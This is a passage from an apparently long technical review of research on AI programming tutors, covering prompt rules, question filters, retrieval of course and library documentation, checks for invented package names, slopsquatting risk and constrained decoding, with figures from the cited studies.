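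### Rules against a model's habits

The content of a rule seems to matter more than its wording. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Four rules in each task were ordinary, such as which language to use, and the other two went against what Tang expected a model to do by default.

In 247 programs, the models broke the ordinary rules once in 988 checks. They broke the rules that went against their habits 46 times in 494 checks, or 9.3%. Most of these failures came from two web-design tasks whose rules required a separate method for styling. The models put the styling directly into the main code, as they usually do, in 17 of 21 programs for one task and 19 of 21 for the other. The first task's rules also required everything to be in a single file, but the required styling method needs a second file, so the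 prompt was partly at fault. A tutor's developer could make the same mistake by asking the model to show the exact correction and also to write no code.

Programs written from the shortest versions of the rules, which averaged 122 characters, and the longest, which averaged 428, both followed about 97% of the rules. Tang had hoped that compact rules would work better. The result is weak evidence against the idea that wordy instructions were the Duck's main problem, because Tang's prompts were fairly short and the number of rules stayed at six.

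In another experiment, closer to what a programming teacher might want, Tang gave Anthropic's model Opus eight prohibitions in Python and had it write nine programs under each. Opus followed seven of them every time, including bans on the `logging` module and on f-strings, a common way of inserting values into text. It broke the eighth every time. That rule banned `urllib`, a standard-library module for working with web addresses, and required a lower-level method instead. Opus fetched pages with the lower-level method but used `urllib.parse` to split up the addresses.

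Tang thinks the model uses the module so habitually for web addresses that a one-sentence ban couldn't stop it. The rule may also have been too broad, because the model could have read it as banning only the use of `urllib` to fetch pages, not everything in the module. A ban on `sum()` might fail in a similar way, with the model writing a proper loop for the main exercise and then using `sum()` in a side remark about checking the result.

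These results are encouraging for avoid sets. A recent model had no failures on most bans, while GPT-3.5 needed a second draft and a keyword search. But Tang's models wrote programs, and a tutor mostly writes explanations, so the rates may not apply to tutoring.

Keyword searches can produce false alarms. Tang's scoring program first reported 73 broken rules. Corrections reduced the count to 47, so 26 of the original reports (36%) were false alarms. Some came from forbidden words in comments, and others from variables that shared a module's name. An avoid set that contains `sum` could raise a false alarm whenever a tutor writes "the sum of the numbers".

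Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, tried many prompts for Dodona, a platform for learning to code. They found that describing what the model should do worked better than prohibitions such as "do not" or "never use", which many teachers would naturally write. The prohibitions seemed to confuse the model or draw its attention to what they were meant to prevent. Instead of "do not use `sum()`", a teacher might write "add the numbers with a loop and a running total".

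The evidence for this advice is thin. Van Mullem and colleagues ran quick, informal trials with one model and gave no figures for the comparison. They also scored answers by how well they matched an expert's teaching points, not by whether they followed a rule. Tang also suspects that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but has not tested this. The positive version still has a practical advantage because it gives the model the method the class is practising.

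A rule to admit uncertainty is harder to assess, because it only works if the model can detect when it might be wrong. One of Tang's results suggests that models judge code too leniently. When Opus checked finished programs against the rules, it disagreed with the scoring program 40 times and was more lenient in 29 of those cases.

### "Use only the standard library"

A beginner who runs code that imports an uninstalled package gets an error on the first line. A rule to use only the standard library should prevent this, but it may conflict with how a model usually writes code.

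In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, with no rule about libraries. The models' code imported 87 different libraries, of which 47 (54%) were packages and 36 (41%) belonged to the standard library. The researchers couldn't automatically match the other four to either group. Packages were the majority for every model, at 52% to 59%.

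The researchers conclude that models favour packages, but their figures support this only weakly. They counted each library once, however often it appeared, so a standard module imported in 50 answers counts the same as a package imported in one. Some of the questions were also about a particular package, such as NumPy, so importing it was the right choice. The figures do show that a model without instructions will readily use packages, so a course that doesn't want them should say so in its instructions.

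Tang's experiment comes close to testing such a rule directly. One of the six rules in each task restricted which outside code the program could use, and the models followed it in all 247 programs. The scoring program contained a list of standard-library modules, so at least some of these rules probably allowed only the standard library. The tasks may have given the models little reason to use other packages, though. A student's question about how to draw a graph in Python is a harder case, because the usual answer is the package `matplotlib`, and a model that obeys the rule has to suggest something clumsier or explain that the standard library isn't well suited to the job.

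The rule also narrows the names a model is likely to mention, which should make invented packages rarer. It does nothing to stop a model from inventing a function inside a real standard module or misdescribing a real function.

### Filters that screen the question

Some developers put a guardrail in front of the model to block certain questions. In *CodeGuard*, Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues (2026) built one for computer-science courses. It classifies questions as irrelevant to the course, relevant and safe, or relevant but unsafe. Unsafe questions include requests for harmful software and for complete answers to graded work.

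The filter, PromptShield, is a small language model that only classifies text. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 questions and tested it on 1,000 others. They report an F1 score of 0.93 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of a group's questions that the filter finds with the share of the questions it assigns to that group that belong there. Claude 3.7 scored 0.64 and GPT-4o scored 0.62 when given a definition and one example of each group. Random guessing scored 0.33.

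PromptShield had an advantage in this comparison because its training questions came from the same sources as the test questions. Those sources also differed by group. The irrelevant questions came from general collections, with anything about programming filtered out. The safe ones came mostly from collections of programming exercises, and two language models wrote the unsafe ones on request. PromptShield may therefore have learned to recognize the style of each source as much as the intention behind a question. The paper's abstract also states that CodeGuard reduces harmful or forbidden code by 30–65%, but in the body this range describes PromptShield's lead over the other filters. Nobody had used CodeGuard in a classroom when the paper appeared.

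Real students' questions would be harder to sort. One of the unsafe categories is "unauthorized debugging for credit", which covers a student who pastes in a failing project and asks for corrections. Most programming tutors are meant to help with failing code. Whether a request is allowed depends on the course and on whether the work is graded, and often neither is clear from the question.

Off-topic questions may not be much of a problem. Sheese and colleagues read 2,082 distinct questions to CodeHelp and found three unrelated to the course. A filter that caught those three but wrongly blocked 2% of the rest would have stopped about 42 legitimate questions. Requests for complete solutions are more common, so a filter for those would have more to catch.

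A question filter can miss false advice because it doesn't check the answer. Any sensible filter would have let the "Hello World" question through, since only the reply was wrong.

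## Retrieving course material and library documentation

Rules and filters give the model no new facts. If a student asks how `split()` treats spaces, or which way of reversing a list the lecturer showed, the model answers from what it learned in training unless someone supplies the relevant page. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this step. A program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input.

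### From a question to a passage

*Leveraging Lecture Content for Improved Feedback* (Jacobs and Jaschke, 2024) describes Tutor Kai, a programming tutor at the University of Siegen in Germany. It stores transcripts of the course's lectures, which a speech-recognition model produced from recordings.

Before students ask questions, a program splits the transcripts into passages of 512 characters, or about 80 words. Each passage repeats the last 64 characters of the one before, so that a sentence at the boundary is less likely to lose its meaning. Splitting by length is simple, but it can separate a warning from the example it refers to. With written material, a developer can keep each code snippet or error message in a single passage of its own, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) do in *EduGuard*.

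An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the program ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (1, 2) scores 1 with a passage at (2, 4) and 0.8 with a passage at (2, 1). Real vectors contain many more numbers. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one embedding model that produces 3,072 numbers for every text.

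Ranking by meaning can match "my loop never stops" with a passage on exit conditions even if they share no words. It is less reliable for exact names. `IndexError` and `KeyError` mean similar things, but a student who gets one of these errors needs the page about that specific error. Many systems therefore run a second search for exact words, usually with a formula called BM25. It gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, gives more points for rare words, and adjusts for the passage's length. Chen and colleagues found BM25 effective for matching coding tasks to the right page of documentation.

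The program now has two rankings. It can't sensibly add the scores, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed limit. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's place in the two lists:

score(d) = 1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the places of passage d, and k is a constant, usually 60. Suppose a student asks why `my_str[11]` raises an IndexError, and the two searches rank three passages like this:

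| Passage | Place by meaning | Place by exact words | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Python numbers the characters in a string | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323 |
| List of Python's exceptions | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320 |
| Taking slices of a string | 2 | 10 | 1/62 + 1/70 = 0.0304 |

The passage that explains the mistake comes first, although the exact-word search ranked the list of exceptions higher. The formula strongly favours passages that both searches return. A passage ranked 40th by both scores 0.0200, while a passage ranked first by one and not returned by the other scores 0.0164. This could be a drawback when only the exact-word search has found the function the student asked about.

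Finally, the program copies the best few passages into the prompt. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (Ma, Krone Martins and Lopes, 2024) describes a system, RAGMan, whose prompt has six parts: the tutor's role, the goal of the assignment, a short specification, the retrieved texts, the conversation so far, and instructions for answering. Adding more passages doesn't always help. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models often make less use of information in the middle of a long input.

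Students send Tutor Kai a program rather than a question, so it needs an extra step before it can search the lectures. GPT-4 reads the task, the code, the compiler's output and the test results. It names up to two concepts that the student seems to be missing and writes a search question for each, such as "How does recursion work in Python?" Tutor Kai retrieves four passages per question, and GPT-4 then writes the feedback, with footnotes that open the lecture video at the right moment. With the extra step, students waited about 18 seconds for the first word, compared with one or two seconds for feedback without the lectures.

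### What the classroom evaluations measured

Most evaluations of these tutors measured whether students used and liked them. None of the next three reports an error rate.

Jacobs and Jaschke let 15 students choose between feedback with and without lecture passages. The students chose the version with passages 96 times out of 574, mainly for harder problems, and said the links helped them find the concepts they needed.

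In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026) gave 39 business students in Linz, Austria, a Python tutor that searches slides, annotated code examples and assignment texts. The researchers sorted the students' questions by type and surveyed their opinions. The students rated the tutor well for consistency with the course and for trust in its answers, but beginners have difficulty judging whether answers fit the course or deserve trust.

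Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2026), in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, state that restricting their tutor to course files "eliminates hallucinations". They asked 13 people who had used the tutor for 30 to 45 minutes how useful and easy to use it was and whether they would use it again, but didn't check its answers. The restriction also relies partly on an instruction in the system prompt, and models sometimes fail to follow such instructions.

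Ma and colleagues did check the answers given by RAGMan, a set of optional tutors they offered to 455 students at the University of California, Irvine, for five course projects. Each tutor searched the project descriptions and 195 forum posts from the previous year. The first author, who was also a teaching assistant on the course, read 248 conversations and judged 98% of the answers to in-scope questions "good". The figure was 81% for questions about other assignments or unrelated topics, where a polite refusal could count as good. These results are encouraging, but the only judge had helped to build the tool. The researchers also didn't test a version without retrieval, so we can't tell how much the search contributed to the 98%.

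The grading could be strict. When a student asked how to get the length of the text in a file, the tutor recommended reading the file into a string and calling `len()`. Ma and colleagues marked this answer as bad because it loads the whole file into memory and because the project was meant to teach `seek()` and `tell()`, which move and report a position in a file. But the advice was correct, and it may even have answered the student's question better than `tell()` would, since `tell()` reports a position in bytes and an accented letter can take up more than one. The tutor failed to fit its answer to the course, even though it had the project's description in its store.

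Two other experiments compared answers with and without retrieval. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) cites work by Hicke and colleagues in which retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy on course questions from 0.40 to 0.73. Their score combined factual correctness with groundedness (whether the answer rests on evidence), so part of the gain may come simply from the model having evidence to use. Hossain and colleagues scored the two separately for a small model. Basic retrieval cut unsupported claims from 16.8% to 10.8% but raised correct answers only from 82.5% to 84.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Retrieval may therefore do more to ground answers in course material than to make them correct.

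### A style guide that is always in the prompt

If the relevant document is short, a developer can include all of it in the prompt instead of searching it. *CodeStylist* (Dickey, Vento and colleagues, 2026) does this with the rules for naming, layout and comments in a C programming course at Purdue University. It numbers the lines of the student's files and sends them to GPT-4o with the course's style standard. The model returns a list of possible violations, each with a file, a line range and an explanation.

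Eighteen members of the teaching staff tried the tool on files they chose themselves. On average they estimated that 60.7% of the feedback was correct, with individual estimates from 4% to 100%. These are impressions from different files, so they are weak evidence of the true error rate. The staff's complaints are more informative. They reported wrong line numbers and feedback that contradicted the standard, and one teaching assistant called it "not accurate towards the actual code standard it was tested against". The right document was in every prompt, so these errors came from the model misreading the standard, the code or both, not from a failed search.

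Dickey and colleagues recommend that ordinary programs check the objective rules, such as line length, and that the model only explain the results.

### Documentation for libraries that keep changing

For library documentation there are proper error counts, although they come from a much harder setting than a first-year course. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, studied frameworks for building applications around language models, such as LangChain and AutoGen. They had Mistral and DeepSeek models write 100 Python files and checked the import statements by hand. In 84 files they found at least one error, and 228 errors in all:

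| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Real component, imported from the wrong place | 93 |
| Import statement missing | 79 |
| Component or library that doesn't exist | 28 |
| Outdated usage | 17 |
| Import that the program never uses | 11 |

A typical error was `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI`. `ChatOpenAI` exists, but it is now in a separate package, `langchain_openai`. The last kind of error is harmless but makes up few of the errors overall.

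The researchers then built a system that works in a loop. An analyser lists the libraries the task needs. A retrieval program finds their official documentation through an ordinary web search, without the vectors described above, and extracts import statements and short examples. A model writes the code from this material, and another program compiles it and installs missing packages. A validator then compares the result with the documentation and sends back corrections.

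On 300 new tasks, this reduced library-related errors by between 38.1% and 54.6%, depending on the model:

| Model | Errors without the system | Errors with it | Files judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 104 | 81% → 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 114 | 71% → 83% |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 122 | 67% → 82% |
| Mistral | 302 | 137 | 64% → 78% |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 176 | 61% → 77% |

A file counted as correct if it compiled and used its libraries properly, so a correct file might still do the wrong job. GPT-5's invented libraries fell from 28 to 11, but its imports from the wrong place fell only from 35 to 31, which is a little surprising because the documentation should give the right place directly.

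To see how much of the improvement came from retrieval, Majdoub and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, using DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Library errors | Files judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 114 | 83% |
| Without compilation | 132 | 81% |
| Without the validator | 149 | 78% |
| Without the analyser | 164 | 76% |
| Without documentation | 177 | 75% |
| Model alone | 196 | 71% |

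Of the system's four parts, retrieval mattered most. The full system avoided 82 errors, and removing the documentation brought back 63 of them. Removing each part in turn brought back 166 errors in total, about twice the number avoided, so the avoided errors can't be divided among the parts, which depend on each other. Without the analyser, for example, the retrieval program has no list of libraries to look up.

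These frameworks are a hard case because their developers keep moving components. A model's training text contains several layouts of LangChain, most of them out of date, and the student's request doesn't show which one is installed. The standard library changes much more slowly, and the training text contains a great many correct uses of `len()` and `range()`. Majdoub and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to more stable libraries, so 84% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of a tutor for beginners.

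Retrieval helps more when a course uses an unusual package. Chen and colleagues tested four models on functions from four less common Python libraries and found that retrieval improved their performance by 83% to 220%. This is close to a best case, because the researchers made each task from an example in the documentation and left that example among the material the models could retrieve. Examples helped the models more than descriptions or lists of parameters did. A teacher who writes documentation for a course's own package should probably include several examples, since Chen and colleagues also found that an example of a different use can mislead the model.

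### Where retrieval breaks

The search may return the wrong passage. For the CodeHelp user who called `remove()` on a string, both kinds of search would probably rank the page on the list method highly, because it contains the word "remove" and covers a similar topic. A model that based its answer on that page could then wrongly describe the student's call as valid.

Retrieving the wrong passage does the most harm when the model would have answered correctly without it. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) found that documentation raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls to rarely used functions from 38.58% to 47.94%. But for common functions, a poor search lowered performance by as much as 39 percentage points. Beginners mostly use common functions, so a tutor that always retrieves documentation could do worse than one without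 retrieval. Jain and colleagues suggest retrieving only when a function's name is missing from an index of known functions or when the model assigns its own answer a low probability.

Sometimes the stored course material lacks the detail needed to answer a question. In a sample of EduGuard's errors, Hossain and colleagues attributed 31% to this problem.

Version errors are harder to notice, because the old and new pages for a function are often nearly identical and score almost the same in any search. A store built from the Python 3.12 documentation would support advice to import `telnetlib`, which fails for a student using 3.13. One remedy is to label every passage with its version and search only the version the student has installed. Even with current documentation from the web, outdated usage made up 31 of GPT-5's 104 remaining errors in the experiment by Majdoub and colleagues. Course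 material can also go out of date. RAGMan's forum posts came from the previous year, so an answer that was correct then could be wrong if the assignment had changed.

Many questions are about the student's own code, so no document can answer them. Groher and colleagues sorted 304 messages that students sent without their task or code attached automatically. Only 5 were about the course material, while 34 were about errors in code and 31 contained only code. The largest group, with 61 messages, asked for explanations of concepts, which slides can help answer.

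Tutor Kai writes its own search questions, which only partly solves this problem. If GPT-4 misdiagnoses a student as not understanding recursion, the search will return an accurate lecture passage about recursion, and the feedback will cite it to support the wrong diagnosis.

A model can also fail to use the right passage when it is in the prompt. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries and asked 11 models to write an example of each changed function. They chose older models, such as GPT-4o mini, whose training had ended before the changes. Given a short description of the change, the models used it in 74.64% of their programs, and 42.55% of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation raised the figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. Multiplying these last two figures gives a rough overall success rate of 62% with the full documentation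 in the prompt.

In one failure, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for a new function, `numpy.unique_values`, but called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. Another program called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except for one option, which it misspelled as `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. The models had the most trouble with functions whose parameters had changed, possibly because the familiar names led them to use the old parameters.

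The 62% understates how well the models read the documentation. Even with the best prompts, nearly half of the remaining crashes came from ordinary mistakes unrelated to the change. Telling the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of programs that ran from about 66% to about 74%. Newer models should also do better, though GPT-5's misplaced imports suggest the problem persists.

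Footnotes like Tutor Kai's let a student compare the advice with its source. However, *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* cites tests in which systems made claims that their cited sources didn't support. Footnotes also help only if students check them. Jacobs and Jaschke didn't record how much of the linked videos students watched, and many of their students said they hadn't questioned the feedback, although they knew that an AI had written it.

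## Checking that the named libraries and functions exist

A model sometimes names a function that doesn't exist, even with the right documentation in its prompt. An ordinary program can catch many of these mistakes before the student reads the answer, because Python and its package registry list most of the names that code can import.

### From an answer to a list of names

For Python, the check can work like this:

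1. Extract the code from the answer and parse it with Python's `ast` module, which turns source code into a tree with a labelled node for every import, function call and variable.
2. Collect the imported names and keep only the part before the first dot, so that `import os.path` gives `os`.
3. Cross off the names in `sys.stdlib_module_names`, the interpreter's list of standard modules, and the names of the student's own files.
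4. Look up the remaining names in PyPI. The registry returns status code 200 if it has a package with that name and 404 if it doesn't.
5. After a 404, consult a table of modules whose packages have a different name, and look up the package's name instead.
6. For every function that the code takes from a module, check that the module contains it.

| Line in the answer | Result |
|---|---|
| `import os.path` | Passes at step 3, since `os` is a standard module |
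| `import cv2` | Passes at step 5, since the module comes from the package `opencv-python` |
| `from statistics import average` | Fails at step 6, since the module's function is `mean` |

Functions such as `len()` need no import. The program can check these names against Python's `builtins` module and any functions that the code itself defines.

The check should run on the student's version of Python, because the list of standard modules changes between versions. The list is the same on every operating system, so `import curses` passes the check even on Windows, where the import normally fails.

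The simplest way to do step 6 is to import the module and check whether it has the attribute. Importing a module runs its code, which is usually fine for the standard library but unwise for an unknown package. Kitsios, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *No More Import Errors*, read the module's source code without running it. They use the module's declared list of public names if it has one, and otherwise collect the public definitions at the top level of its main file. This can miss modules written in C and names that a module creates only when it runs.

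Extracting the names is harder than it looks. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that covers the first five steps and asks the model to try again when a name fails. Their first version searched the whole reply and mistook ordinary words such as "github" for package names. It ran out of attempts on 79% of prompts. Searching only code blocks lowered this to 57%, and adding a table of 24 import names and a software fix lowered it to 30%. The three sets of prompts only partly overlapped, so the comparison is rough, but many of the early alarms were clearly false.

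A tutor that isn't allowed to write code blocks puts its function names in sentences. The developer can tell the model to format every name as inline code, so that a program can parse `word.replace(character, '')` as a small expression. The program will probably miss any name written in plain text.

### Method calls need types

The line `word.remove(character)`, written by a CodeHelp user, would have passed all six steps because it imports nothing. The syntax tree shows only that the code calls something named `remove` on a variable named `word`. To catch the error, a checker has to determine that `word` is a string, since lists have a `remove()` method but strings don't.

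Sometimes the code reveals this:

| Earlier line | What a checker can infer about `word` |
|---|---|
| `word = "banana"` | A string, from the quotation marks |
| `word = input()` | A string, because `input()` always returns one |
| `def shorten(word: str):` | A string, from the type annotation |
| `def shorten(word):` | Nothing |

Beginners usually write functions in the last form. A checker can look at what the program passes to `shorten()`, but the student may not have written any calls to it yet. If the checker reports every call it can't resolve, it will raise many false alarms, but if it ignores those calls, it will miss this error. This is one reason Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimated that checkers of this kind could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of library hallucinations.

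In the CodeHelp case, the student's error message would have shown that the object was a string and had no `remove` method. Python's message for this error is `'str' object has no attribute 'remove'`, where `str` means the string type. A tutor that receives the message can pass the type to the checker, which can then look for `remove` among the string methods.

### How often models invent packages

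The best measurements concern package hallucination, in which a model's output includes an import or install command for a package that isn't in the registry. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) examined 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the share of packages that didn't exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The samples contained 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

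Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. Python had higher rates than JavaScript for every model:

| Model | Python package mentions that were invented | Python answers with at least one |
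|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 3.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other partly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of all prompts.

A tutor for beginners would probably invent packages less often than these studies found, because neither study used questions from a programming course and first-year exercises rarely need a package. Across Churilov's five models, 2% to 3% of the packages in answers to real Stack Overflow questions were invented, compared with about 5% for questions written by a language model.

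### Why the earlier counts were too high

Churilov first published rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. They fell by about a fifth in November 2026, after every suspicious name was checked against the live registries. The earlier versions had used package lists from 2025, which lacked packages that appeared later.

The new check used two separate lookup services for each registry and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups returned 404. If a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the time the model wrote the name, and still counted the name as invented if the package was created later.

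The corrections removed 296 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,394 apparent inventions:

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed | 51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| Unclear result or spelling variant | 12 |

For every model, the largest correction was for import names that differ from the package's name on PyPI. `import cv2` is correct Python, but a program that looks up `cv2` on PyPI finds nothing and counts it as invented. `pip install cv2` is a real mistake, though, because the installer fetches whatever has that exact name. Churilov therefore excused a name only if the models had never told anyone to install it. The table of import names covers about 1,157 modules, so some correct imports of rarer packages probably still count as invented.

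This makes it hard to say whether models have improved since 2024. Churilov's rates lie between the earlier study's best result, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, and its commercial average of 5.2%. But Churilov had reused the earlier study's method of extracting names, so the 2024 figures are probably too high for the same reason. If they also fell by a fifth, the commercial average would be about 4.2%, and the newer models would show no clear improvement.

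Leaving out the list of standard modules can cause a larger error. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open-weight models to recommend packages, and 24.7% of the Python recommendations were invented. Without the list, the figure would have been 32.3%, because modules such as `os` and `math` aren't in PyPI, and nearly a quarter of the apparent inventions would have been real modules. In another of their tests, the difference reached 9.4 percentage points.

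Djire and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated Python's rates by up to this much, but their experiment doesn't show it. Churilov found no standard modules among more than 3,400 suspicious names from the earlier method, so that method had apparently already removed the standard modules. Still, a developer who skips step 3 can expect many false alarms.

### What to do after a failed lookup

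A tutor can discard an answer that fails the check and ask for another. In Raj and Sahu's test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, needed a retry on 114 of 300 prompts, and the retry fixed 28 of them. A larger Llama model then fixed 14 of the 85 failures it received. The remaining 72 prompts (24%) would have ended with a warning to the user.

More than a third of the prompts were designed to make the model invent something. The small model never ran out of attempts on ordinary data-engineering tasks, but it did on 73% of the prompts that most strongly encouraged invention.

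Other remedies try to prevent the invention. Djire and colleagues compared several on their small models, with these results for Python:

| Method | Invented packages |
|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 24.7% |
| Always choosing the most probable token | 19.3% |
| Asking the model to check and revise its list | 19.0% |
| Adding entries from the registry to the prompt | 11.5% |

The last method made matters worse in JavaScript for seven of the eight models, so it needs testing for each language.

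Spracklen and colleagues tried similar remedies on their 2024 models. Adding registry entries lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 12.2%, and asking CodeLlama to check its own answers lowered its rate only from 26.3% to 25.5%. Further training on answers without invented packages lowered the rates much more, to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and 10.3% for CodeLlama. They report that their remedies preserved the quality of the code. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PackMonitor* that the retrained models often failed to follow a required output format. This could be a serious drawback for a tutor that depends on a long system prompt.

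A student can also introduce a false name. When Djire and colleagues told the models to install packages that don't exist, 66% to 80% of the Python packages in the replies were invented. Larger models may be less prone to this, but a student who half-remembers a package's name is making much the same request. The tutor can also look up the names in the student's question and tell the model which ones it didn't find.

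### A registered name can still be dangerous

Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a package name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it. The lookup then succeeds, and a student who follows the tutor's advice installs the malicious code. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, published in Communications of the ACM, Spracklen raises this objection to relying on a master list and recommends adding curated lists of known good packages.

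The risk for any one name seems small so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, people registered 25 (about 1%) within six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov accidentally left a list of these shared names public for six months, then used the mistake to test whether publishing the names made people more likely to register them. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case. The experiment could have detected only a large increase, such as from 1% to about 10%.

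Raj and Sahu's tool raised 179 alarms, half of them for packages that were already on PyPI. A classifier flagged these packages, mainly because they had few maintainers or no link to a page on GitHub, where programmers publish code. The researchers call them squats or low-quality lookalikes but didn't confirm that any were malicious.

Many of these alarms were probably about correct code. Of the 90 that concerned registered packages, 54 involved six names: `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. Each matches the import name of a well-known package, apart from capital letters. `from PIL import Image` works if the student has installed Pillow, but `pip install pil` requests a different package. The tool checks its table of import names only after a 404, which registered names don't trigger, so it couldn't recognize these imports as valid.

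They chose this order because, if the table came first, an attacker who registered `cv2` could avoid the classifier. A tutor could keep that protection and avoid many of the false alarms by applying the table to import statements and checking the exact name in every install command, much as Churilov did.

### Allowing only the standard library

A beginners' course can avoid most of this by rejecting every import that isn't a standard module. The student then has nothing to install, so an invented package can't lead to an attacker's code. The checker no longer needs the registry lookup, the table of import names or the classifier from steps 4 and 5. It should also reject any `pip install` command in the answer, since standard modules don't need one.

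The checker will reject some good answers, because models readily use packages outside the list unless told not to. If the course teaches `numpy` or `matplotlib`, the instructor can add them. The list is still short enough for one person to review, unlike a registry.

Like the same rule in a system prompt, the restriction doesn't address errors in how code uses standard modules and built-in types. For example, `word.replace(character, '')` on a line of its own calls a real method but leaves `word` unchanged. Python strings can't be changed, so the student has to store the result.

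### Blocking invalid names while the model writes

The checks so far wait for an answer and then reject it. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is choosing each token. A program sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

P′(t) = P(t) / S if token t is allowed, and 0 if it isn't

Here P(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and S is the sum of the probabilities of the allowed tokens. Suppose a model has written `from statistics import` and gives `average` a probability of 0.70, `mean` 0.24 and `median` 0.06. The module has no `average`, so S is 0.30. The new probabilities are 0 for `average`, 0.80 for `mean` and 0.20 for `median`.

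Most package names consist of several tokens, so *PackMonitor* allows a token only if the name so far still matches the start of a name on its list, and allows a space or new line only when the name is complete. The list contains 706,618 PyPI packages and is applied only to `pip install` commands. In tests on five older open-weight models, *PackMonitor* lowered the rate of invented packages from 3–8% to zero and made the models 7–28% slower.

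The zero is expected because the model can write only names on the list. The method doesn't prevent the model from choosing an unsuitable or malicious package. It could even steer the model towards one, because blocking an invented name leaves the real names that begin the same way. More than half of the names that every one of Churilov's models invented were a single edit away from a registered package.

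Kitsios and colleagues applied the idea to import statements. Their models wrote automated tests for professional Python and Java projects, each with roughly 100,000 valid imports. The system lets the model write normally until it produces an invalid import. If the imported name exists elsewhere in the project, the system corrects the path. Otherwise it discards the line and restricts the model to valid imports for the rest of the import statements.

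A simpler version often got stuck. In one case, Llama 3.3 was about to write `import numpy` in a project that didn't have NumPy. After `import`, the constraint forced the model to choose a valid module instead. The model then started another `import` line, apparently still trying to import NumPy, and kept adding valid imports without ever reaching the test.

The researchers reduced this problem with beam search, which keeps two continuations and compares them a few tokens later. In the example, `import` had a probability of 0.97 and `from` only 0.03, but the modules that followed `import` were improbable, so `from sympy import Matrix` had the higher probability overall. For one model writing Java tests, the simple version got stuck in 16 of the 22 cases where it had prevented an import error. With beam search and the path correction, this happened once.

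Kitsios and colleagues compared their system with three other remedies, using two models and two kinds of test:

| Method | Python import errors | Java import errors | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 113 | 93 | 100% |
| Retrieval: adding relevant valid imports to the prompt | 46 | 46 | 45% |
| Agentic repair: running the test and returning the error to the model | 28 | 61 | 43% |
| Dependency resolution: working out the imports from the test's code | 14 | 6 | 10% |
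| Constrained decoding | 0 | 0 | 0% |

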